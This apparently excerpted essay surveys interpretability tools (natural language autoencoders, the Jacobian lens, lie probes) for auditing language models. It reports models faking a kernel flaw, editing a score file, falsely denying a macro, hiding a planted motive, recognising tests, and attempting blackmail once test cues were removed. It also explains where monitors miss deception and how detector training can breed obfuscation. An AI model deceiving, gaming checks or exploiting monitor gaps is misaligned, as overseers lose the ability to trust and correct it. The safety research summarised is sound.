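Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text about it, and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild *h*. For each activation, the program subtracts *R(z)* from *h* entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. 𝔼 is the average over many activations and texts. The researchers compare the result with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder 0.15, the autoencoder would explain 70 percent of the variation. The researchers' autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent.

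Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce the difference between its output and the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes descriptions, a program scores each one by how closely the reconstructor recovers the activation from it, and training makes descriptions like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did turn to gibberish while the error kept falling. The researchers therefore started by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read many passages and described what a language model would probably be attending to at the point where each one broke off. They also penalized the verbalizer when its wording drifted too far.

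The researchers reworded the finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French to check for a hidden code. The reconstructor did almost as well as before, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the verbalizer often invents details, such as a quotation that was not in the inspected model's input, and the researchers advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens.

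A fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an auditor can use such descriptions. The model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It seemed to persistently represent the user's first language as Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for this beforehand, and the faulty examples are evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer.

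### Finding the words a model is disposed to say

The second method, the Jacobian lens, produces a list of single words. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to.

Suppose someone slightly changes one number in an activation halfway through the model. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vectors, both for the current token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the amount by which each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers calculate such tables for a thousand texts and average them:

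$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, *ℓ* is the layer, *t* is the position of the token where the change occurs, and *t′* is that position or any later one. The effect of a change in a single text depends partly on the text's subject, so averaging across texts shows what an activation tends to make the model say in general.

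To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average table and then apply the step with which the model normally turns its last vector into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the model's table for converting a vector into scores, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the reading. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and so treats every layer as if it used the same format as the final layer. This works well for late layers but often gives nonsense for earlier ones.

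When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49. The lens showed 21 rising to the top of the list first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. The model had not written down 21 or 42.

The lens doesn't show how its words relate to one another, and it covers only concepts that fit into a single token. But it contains no second language model that could generate a made-up account. An auditor might use the lens to find a suspicious moment and the autoencoder to get a fuller account of it, which would still need checking.

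### Changing the reading to see whether the answer changes

As with a probe, a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates this concern with a scoreboard, where changing the number doesn't change who wins the game. To test whether the model used the information, the researchers changed what the lens was reading and let the model continue.

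The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. To finish the sentence, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then supply the number of legs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vector for "spider" and how much along the vector for "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

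Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17 percent, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

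The researchers also built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied them. They split each vector into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also kept the swapped concept from re-entering the part the lens reads, the remainder's effect fell to 6 percent. So for two-step questions like these, the lens reads most of what the model uses.

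That needs testing for each task, though. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever task the researchers gave the model. Swapping in "French" changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the language, but had no effect when they asked it to continue the passage, which it still did in Spanish.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened by editing the verbalizer's text. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time the new line ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were rather odd. The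 result is inconclusive, because adding anything to do with mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, without mentioning any desire for odd numbers, and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect, so the edit probably changed something the model was using to decide. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

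### What the models had left unsaid

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, an overseer learns little from the result about how it behaves at other times. The Chinese factory workers' show created the same problem for their managers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of its conduct and nine of its abilities. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens of the model's output and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. They flagged the transcript if another model judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent of them.

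The researchers also checked 50 transcripts of ordinary work that Anthropic's own staff had done with its coding agent. The method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4 percent as a rough measure of the noise. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10, the model never said it thought it was being tested.

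Most of this is innocent. Some descriptions named a well-known programming benchmark, and recognizing one is no more deceptive than a student recognizing an exam question. Tests of conduct are different. In one, an AI model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test when it gave its reasons, but the verbalizer's text included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

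There is no direct record of what the model recognized, so the researchers tested the method by trying to change what the model recognized. The method flagged more transcripts when they pushed the activations towards recognizing a test, and fewer when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic didn't raise the share of flagged transcripts on any of eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were too small to mean much. These checks make it likely that the method detects recognition of a test, but its percentages are still not the model's own estimate of the odds that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the method detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens analyzed, out of several thousand in an answer, usually didn't include the relevant passage.

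The descriptions also suggested a motive in a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line at the top saying it had not. Anyone reading the script could have seen that the line was false, but it might have been a leftover or a careless mistake. The verbalizer's text described it as a trick to mislead a presumed grader. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic covers the model's unspoken awareness of graders in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests.

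The lens produced similar evidence in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. "Realistic" appeared in the lens at the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably indicates that the model meant the figures to look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but a single word can fit more than one thought, and the model's conduct was already visible when "manipulation" appeared.

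The lens added more information in a case where its words appeared before the model acted. A user asked Opus 4.6 to find a security flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When the model failed, it decided to add a flaw to the code and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. An overseer watching the lens could have stopped the model at that point.

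Inspection can also make a model's misbehavior look less deliberate. During an audit, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. Circuit tracing supported this account. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy at that moment rather than planned to hide it. The model should still have told the user about the faulty tool, but an overseer would correct an unplanned omission differently from planned deception.

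In another experiment, the researchers used the lens to find out what a model would do if it believed a situation was real. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the vectors for about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs.

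In most of those runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognizing the test therefore explained only part of its good conduct. The 7 percent is not a forecast for a real office, because removing so many words may also affect other parts of the model's judgement.

### Searching for a planted motive

In all these cases the auditors had something suspicious to start from. Finding a motive that nobody has described to them is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues had Haiku read invented documents about a study that listed 52 biases of reward models, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion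 to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about this test. It could talk to the suspect model and, depending on the trial, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data, or some combination of these. It had to find the root cause of the suspect model's behaviour and as many of the resulting quirks as possible. Its report counted as finding the root cause only if it showed that the suspect model knew of the biases as a documented flaw in reward models; describing a quirk, such as putting chocolate in everything, was not enough.

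Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer and read descriptions of the activations across it. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that connected the quirks.

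Access to the training data could make up for the lack of an autoencoder. Agents who had only the texts from the first stage of training usually searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. For them the autoencoder was more of a distraction than a help. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and searched mainly there, but they did benefit from the autoencoder.

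However, it did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual quirks, which they still had to discover by trying out requests. It helped explain why a quirk they had already seen was there. That can be more useful to an overseer than a longer list of quirks, because knowing the motive also helps predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Some features of the test made success easier. The model had learned the motive from documents that stated it explicitly, and the verbalizer, as a copy of that model, had inherited that training. A real overseer could also make such a copy, but a real motive might not come from documents. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule that undervalued evidence from a model's internals. The change was sensible, but it helped the tool under test. They had also trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found the concept.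 The output of one trained on later layers mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The Jacobian lens gave a simpler sign of the same motive. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers used it to look for the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers. One or both regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted motive, or when the researchers used the older logit lens on the model that had it. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick those two out of a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

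### Findings in the newest system cards

Anthropic now includes evidence from models' internals when it reports on new models. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 notes that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. This can help an overseer choose a remedy, because clearer instructions might help a model that didn't know it was breaking a rule but will do less for one that knew.

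Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. In the audits for its system card, an investigator examined each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

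These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema objects that the card gives little or no idea of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, since the 43 percent could include both models that behaved better because they suspected a test and models that merely took a puzzle less seriously.

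Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also told the model about the test rather than leaving it to suspect one. But if suspicion has a similar effect, a model could pass an audit because it had silently recognized it, and someone who read only its answers would not know.

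### Which of the maintenance men's secrets would come out?

The planted security flaw is the closest match to the false diagnosis in the tobacco monopoly. The supervisor who exposed that diagnosis had to know machines and look for himself. An overseer who saw "fake" in the lens would have had a reason to doubt the diagnosis without being able to make a better one. In Crozier's terms, the readings reveal some of what a subordinate knows but misreports, and some of what he intends by misreporting it. The findings on evaluation awareness also reveal whether he behaves well partly for an observer's benefit. In the blackmail experiment, researchers even glimpsed what a model might do if it believed its superiors were really about to shut it down.

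The maintenance men's everyday advantage was that only they knew how long a repair needed to take. None of these audits caught a model padding its estimate of how long a job would take, or measured how much better a model could have done a job it did badly. An overseer could use the same tools to look for padding and underperformance, but would need to find a shorter estimate or a better solution in the model's activations, and the model may never have computed one.

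## How much stays unread, and can anyone measure it?

If an overseer searches a model's activations for a shorter estimate of a job and finds none, the tool may have missed one. To judge how likely that is, the overseer needs to know the tool's miss rate, but the several published percentages that resemble a miss rate measure something else.

### What a percentage of variance means

Natural language autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a model's activations, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking an auditor can see by reading the autoencoders' descriptions.

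An invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +3 when the text is in English and −3 when it is in French. The second is +1 when the model believes what it is writing and −1 when it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. A description that gives only the language therefore explains 90 percent of the total variance without showing whether the model is lying, while one that gives only the honesty explains 10 percent. Variance measures how much a number moves, but the number's importance depends on what later layers do with it, and they can multiply a small number by a large weight.

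In real models, too, a small part of an activation can have a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the part a few of the Jacobian lens's words can express accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance at every layer. Yet that part accounted for most of the effect in the previous section's two-step questions, and for even more when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. In that task, the part typically held 6 or 7 percent of a concept's variance, but replacing it with the same part of another item's representation put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 percent.

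A lens that reads less than a tenth of a model's activity can still read most of what matters for a particular task. Much of the rest seems routine. When the researchers suppressed the part the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

But routine processing can matter too. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage whose grammar required an adjective. It supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model which part of speech would come next. The model had used the same grammatical fact both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it. A model that had learned to pad its estimates out of habit might likewise do so without the lens showing it.

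The autoencoders' results also suggest that variance explained is a poor guide to how informative a description is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained facts that they had good reason to think were in the activations. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the ones for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. The three models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. The main stage of training typically doubles the variance explained, from 30 or 40 percent, but it raised the Opus autoencoder's score on one of the tests only from 83 to 86 percent.

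### False details and unread tokens

An auditor also needs to know how much of a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the checkable claims in the descriptions and compare them with the text the inspected model was reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the autoencoder's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training, even as the variance explained rose.

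The researchers looked for ways to spot the false claims. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to worsen the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

All these checks test claims about the text the model had read. Anyone can check a claim that a passage is about Korea by reading the passage, but there is no such text to check for a claim that the model regards a line of code as a trick to mislead a grader. The error rate for claims about the model's own thinking, which matter most to an overseer, is therefore unknown. It could be higher than the rate for claims about the text, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't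 contain.

Many activations are never read at all. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Their study of evaluation awareness sampled 50 tokens per transcript, at one layer. For a 5,000-token answer from a model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, that would be one vector in 9,600. Less information is lost than this ratio suggests, because each layer adds to the previous vector instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers have much in common. But the choice of layer can still decide the result, as it did in the search for the planted motive.

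The description of a well-chosen token can still leave out relevant information. When Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, the descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark didn't mention the suspicion. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off) may be unable to name the cue, although other methods can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and don't know how much it limits their method.

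### No answer key for beliefs

People normally measure a tool's error rate by comparing its readings with the truth. They can check a thermometer, for example, in melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are known. A model's beliefs offer no such reference points, because nobody can directly observe how strongly a model believes that it is being tested. Researchers can only do something that should strengthen or weaken the belief and see whether the reading moves in the right direction.

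The autoencoder passed this kind of check for evaluation awareness, as described in the previous section. That is good evidence that its readings rise when the belief does, but the readings have no fixed scale, because the share of flagged transcripts depends on how many descriptions the researchers read. They flag a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5 percent of ordinary transcripts. With 500 descriptions per transcript, it would wrongly flag 39 percent without any change in the model.

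They could also have asked the model afterwards whether it thought it had been tested. But the question might prompt it to connect clues it had ignored, and a deceptive model might lie.

An intervention may also change the reading without changing the belief. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In the blackmail experiment, removing the vectors for words like "fake" sharply reduced how often Sonnet 4.5 called the situation a test. Nanda points out that the removal may only have made those words harder for the model to say. He still expects some real effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail before the change, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

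Nanda thinks that when the lens and the autoencoder detect the same unspoken suspicion, the agreement somewhat corroborates both. But he expects their results to be correlated, because both rely on how the model represents words. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools would be.

### Lies that researchers planted

Researchers can work around the lack of known correct answers by creating a situation in which they decide what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) does this with a small game. The model's instructions state a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a two-letter code that changes every time. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 by rewarding it for playing this way, until it lied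 to rivals in every trial.

Jayabahu then trained probes to read the true value from the activations, some only on conversations with allies and others on conversations with both allies and rivals. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher output for a random example where the value is 1 than for a random example where it is 0. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every such pair backwards scores 0. On conversations with rivals, the probes trained on both groups scored 1.000 at the model's last layer. Those trained only on allies averaged 0.006 across three separately trained models.

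An overseer might take 0.006 to mean that the model had learned to hide the truth. But the true value was still in the activations, as the other probes showed. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so nothing in the training examples tells the probe which of the two to read. With rivals they are always opposite, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

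A score of 0.006 for the truth is therefore the same result as 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe identified the prescribed answer almost perfectly, although it was meant to identify the truth.

An overseer also can't simply reverse such a probe's output. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the truth was, and for those models the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Someone who had only seen the models talk to allies could not have known whether to reverse the output.

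Ordinary validation doesn't show which probe will fail either. In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared a new probe trained on that wording with a probe he had trained once and left unchanged. Both were right about every ally conversation in the validation set, but on the same rival conversations, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Leaving a probe unchanged isn't always safer, since some unchanged probes also fell well below chance when he applied them to a different task.

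In this experiment, the probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of their advantage. The instructions also stated the secret value outright, so the successful probes may have found a leftover copy of it rather than a belief. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both groups could again reach 1.000 in later layers, but none of the models in that version lied reliably. Still, a probe that can tell truth from the expected answer needs labelled examples of the model lying, and an overseer who has never caught the model lying doesn't have any.

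A probe trained on lies from one setting might detect lies in another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They gave a Gemma model simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained probes to tell the two instructions apart. They cut the last five tokens of each statement so that a probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of more realistic deception.

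A probe with the standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each collection, from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing and concealment, raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after the results were seen. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the differences in performance, far more than the layer or the training statements did.

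The scores behind these averages vary widely. In a game where the researchers had explicitly told the model to lie, the standard probe scored 0.984. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, the same probe scored 0.518, hardly better than chance, and the best specialized probe scored 0.657. Sandbagging is the closest of these to what the maintenance men did when they exaggerated a repair. Yet probes trained directly on examples from a collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections, so the information was nearly always available to someone with the right examples. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use matching probes. The advice is sensible, but it protects least against kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

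### More reasoning without written steps

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For now, this gives overseers something easier to read than the model's activations, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, overseers have to learn more from its activations.

Models are becoming able to do more reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that in some cases this is happening "faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article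 on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for the earlier models in the comparison was about 6 minutes.

The cause appears to be ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without written steps improves as models get better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and also with some design changes. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful to overseers as models grow more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that this ability rises with skill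 at predicting text, and wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models.

The first stage of training is meant to improve prediction, so a developer can't easily avoid this effect without giving up progress. A constant percentage of coverage wouldn't be reassuring, because a tool that keeps missing one unwritten step in ten will miss more steps as models take more of them.

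### Nanda's argument and the replies

In May 2025, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) that interpretability is not an infallible safeguard. Many people had hoped it would be, and Nanda was once among them. They reasoned that a sufficiently clever deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda thought people were right to distrust a model's outward behaviour but had been much less strict about the tools for looking inside, which make errors even when no model is trying to evade them.

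Nanda's hardest problem for the optimists is proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. A search that finds none may have missed it, and Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model to be sure. If an overseer plants 300 lies and the detection tool catches them all, the overseer can be about 95 percent confident that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, which is roughly the standard Nanda has in mind for high reliability, would take 3,000 planted lies without a single miss. Even then, the result would hold only for lies like the planted ones.

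Nanda's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He was writing about safeguards for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and he doubted that any method would be highly reliable for that purpose. He wanted interpretability as one imperfect defence among several because it might fail in different places from the others. He also admitted that he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers working on the problem might find.

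One reply on LessWrong proposed a way to avoid proving a negative. If people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations covered roughly 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. Another objection was to the percentage itself, since a reconstruction can carry over things its makers haven't understood, for example in the exact values of its numbers. Variance explained has much the same problem.

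Another reply argued that an overseer needs to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, because its writer expected future models either to fake good conduct more and more or to help people align each new model better with human wishes. This is promising because current tools can show the direction of change. But comparing one generation of models with the next requires assuming that the tool misses about the same share of deception in both. If newer models do more unwritten reasoning, or if developers have trained them in ways that make a detector stop working, a falling reading could mean either that there is less deception or that the tool is missing more of it.

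Another commenter, who had worked in neuroscience, doubted that easy access would solve as much as people expected. Many neuroscientists seemed to think that neuroscience would be finished if researchers could record every neuron and change it at will, but this commenter thought the deeper obstacles would remain.

Nanda has since become more practical but not much more confident. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why his team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to work it could test on concrete tasks. In 2026, after reproducing the main results of the Jacobian lens on an open model, he called the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but expected it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He wrote in his commentary that "basically no existing interpretability technique" would reliably flag everything that matters.

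### Is a small remainder worth more?

Crozier claimed that an uncertainty becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer, which is worrying if some part of a model always stays unread. By that reasoning, an overseer who learned to read nine tenths of a model could make the last tenth more valuable to the model.

Suppose a model makes 100 false reports, and the overseer's ordinary checks, such as tests and second opinions, catch 90 of them. The overseer then gets a tool that reads activations, and the tool's misses are independent of the ordinary checks' misses.

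| What the overseer relies on | False reports the tool misses | False reports that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks only | no tool | 10 |
| Ordinary checks and a tool that misses 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Only a tool that misses 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only a tool that misses 2 in 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the overseer keeps the ordinary checks, the tool cuts the successful lies from 10 to 1. A lie the tool misses is worth no more to the model than before, because the other checks still catch nine in ten. If the overseer trusts the tool and drops the checks, every lie it misses succeeds. The tool leaves a tenth as many lies unread, but each is worth ten times as much to the model, so the model gets away with as many lies as it did without the tool. This is what Crozier's "direct ratio" would mean if taken literally. If the tool were slightly worse, dropping the checks would leave the overseer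 worse off than before.

Whether rarity adds to the model's power therefore depends mostly on which other checks the overseer stops doing. In the monopoly, managers had already settled nearly everything else by rule, which left them little to bargain with when a machine stopped. An overseer of AI isn't forced into that position but could drift into it, because ordinary checks are expensive and a tool that seems to read minds is a good excuse to cut them. One reply to Nanda named as a major worry that people would become overconfident that their methods catch everything and make decisions on that basis.

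Better reading may also make the lies it misses more harmful. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), the Dario Amodei essay to which Nanda was responding, says companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, sees this as a reason to improve interpretability. If he is right that better tools would open up such jobs, a lie that still got through could do far more damage there than in the work models did before, so what stays unread would matter more than its size suggests. The extra work may still be worth that risk.

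The unread part of a model's activations often gives the model no power, because a zone of uncertainty is a source of power only if it affects somebody. That part may concern only grammar or the length of a line. Or the overseer may be able to check the result without knowing how the model reached it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

It also matters a great deal whether the misses are random. In his introduction to a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin is hopeful that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people get by, provided other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a plan depends on one concept that comes up at ten separate moments. If the tool has an independent 10 percent chance of missing it each time, the chance of missing it all ten times is one in ten billion. But if the concept is among the 10 percent that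 the tool can never read, taking more readings won't help.

Many of the known gaps are of the second kind. The lens can't directly show a concept that takes more than one token, an autoencoder at the wrong layer may never show a motive, and a probe trained on the wrong kind of lie can repeatedly err in the same direction. These gaps could matter a good deal to an overseer who relies on one such tool.

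A model would have to know where a gap was to use it deliberately. The maintenance men knew exactly what the director couldn't check, but a model has no obvious way to find out which of its activations a probe reads. Even if nobody knows about a gap, though, training may favour whatever the tool misses if a developer rewards the model whenever the tool finds nothing wrong.

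## What happens when inspection results are used to train a model?

Training a model against a detector can lead it to misbehave in ways the detector no longer picks up, which is called obfuscation. An overseer who catches a model cheating might train it this way to make it stop. Developers already score a model's answers and shift its weights towards whatever scores well, so they would only need to deduct points whenever a probe or a lens registers deception.

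That sounds like the work of a cunning model. It doesn't take any cunning, though, because selection alone can produce it.

### A thousand variants of one model

Take an invented example. A developer has 1,000 slightly different variants of a model. On some task, 900 of them work honestly and 100 cheat. A detector that reads activations catches 90 of the cheats, while the other 10 happen to cheat in a way that doesn't register. None of the variants knows that the detector exists. (In real training there is usually one set of weights that keeps changing, and tendencies within it compete, but separate variants are easier to count.)

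Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a key part of its training monitor caught about nine in ten realistic reward hacks, which is a decent rate. Reward hacks are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

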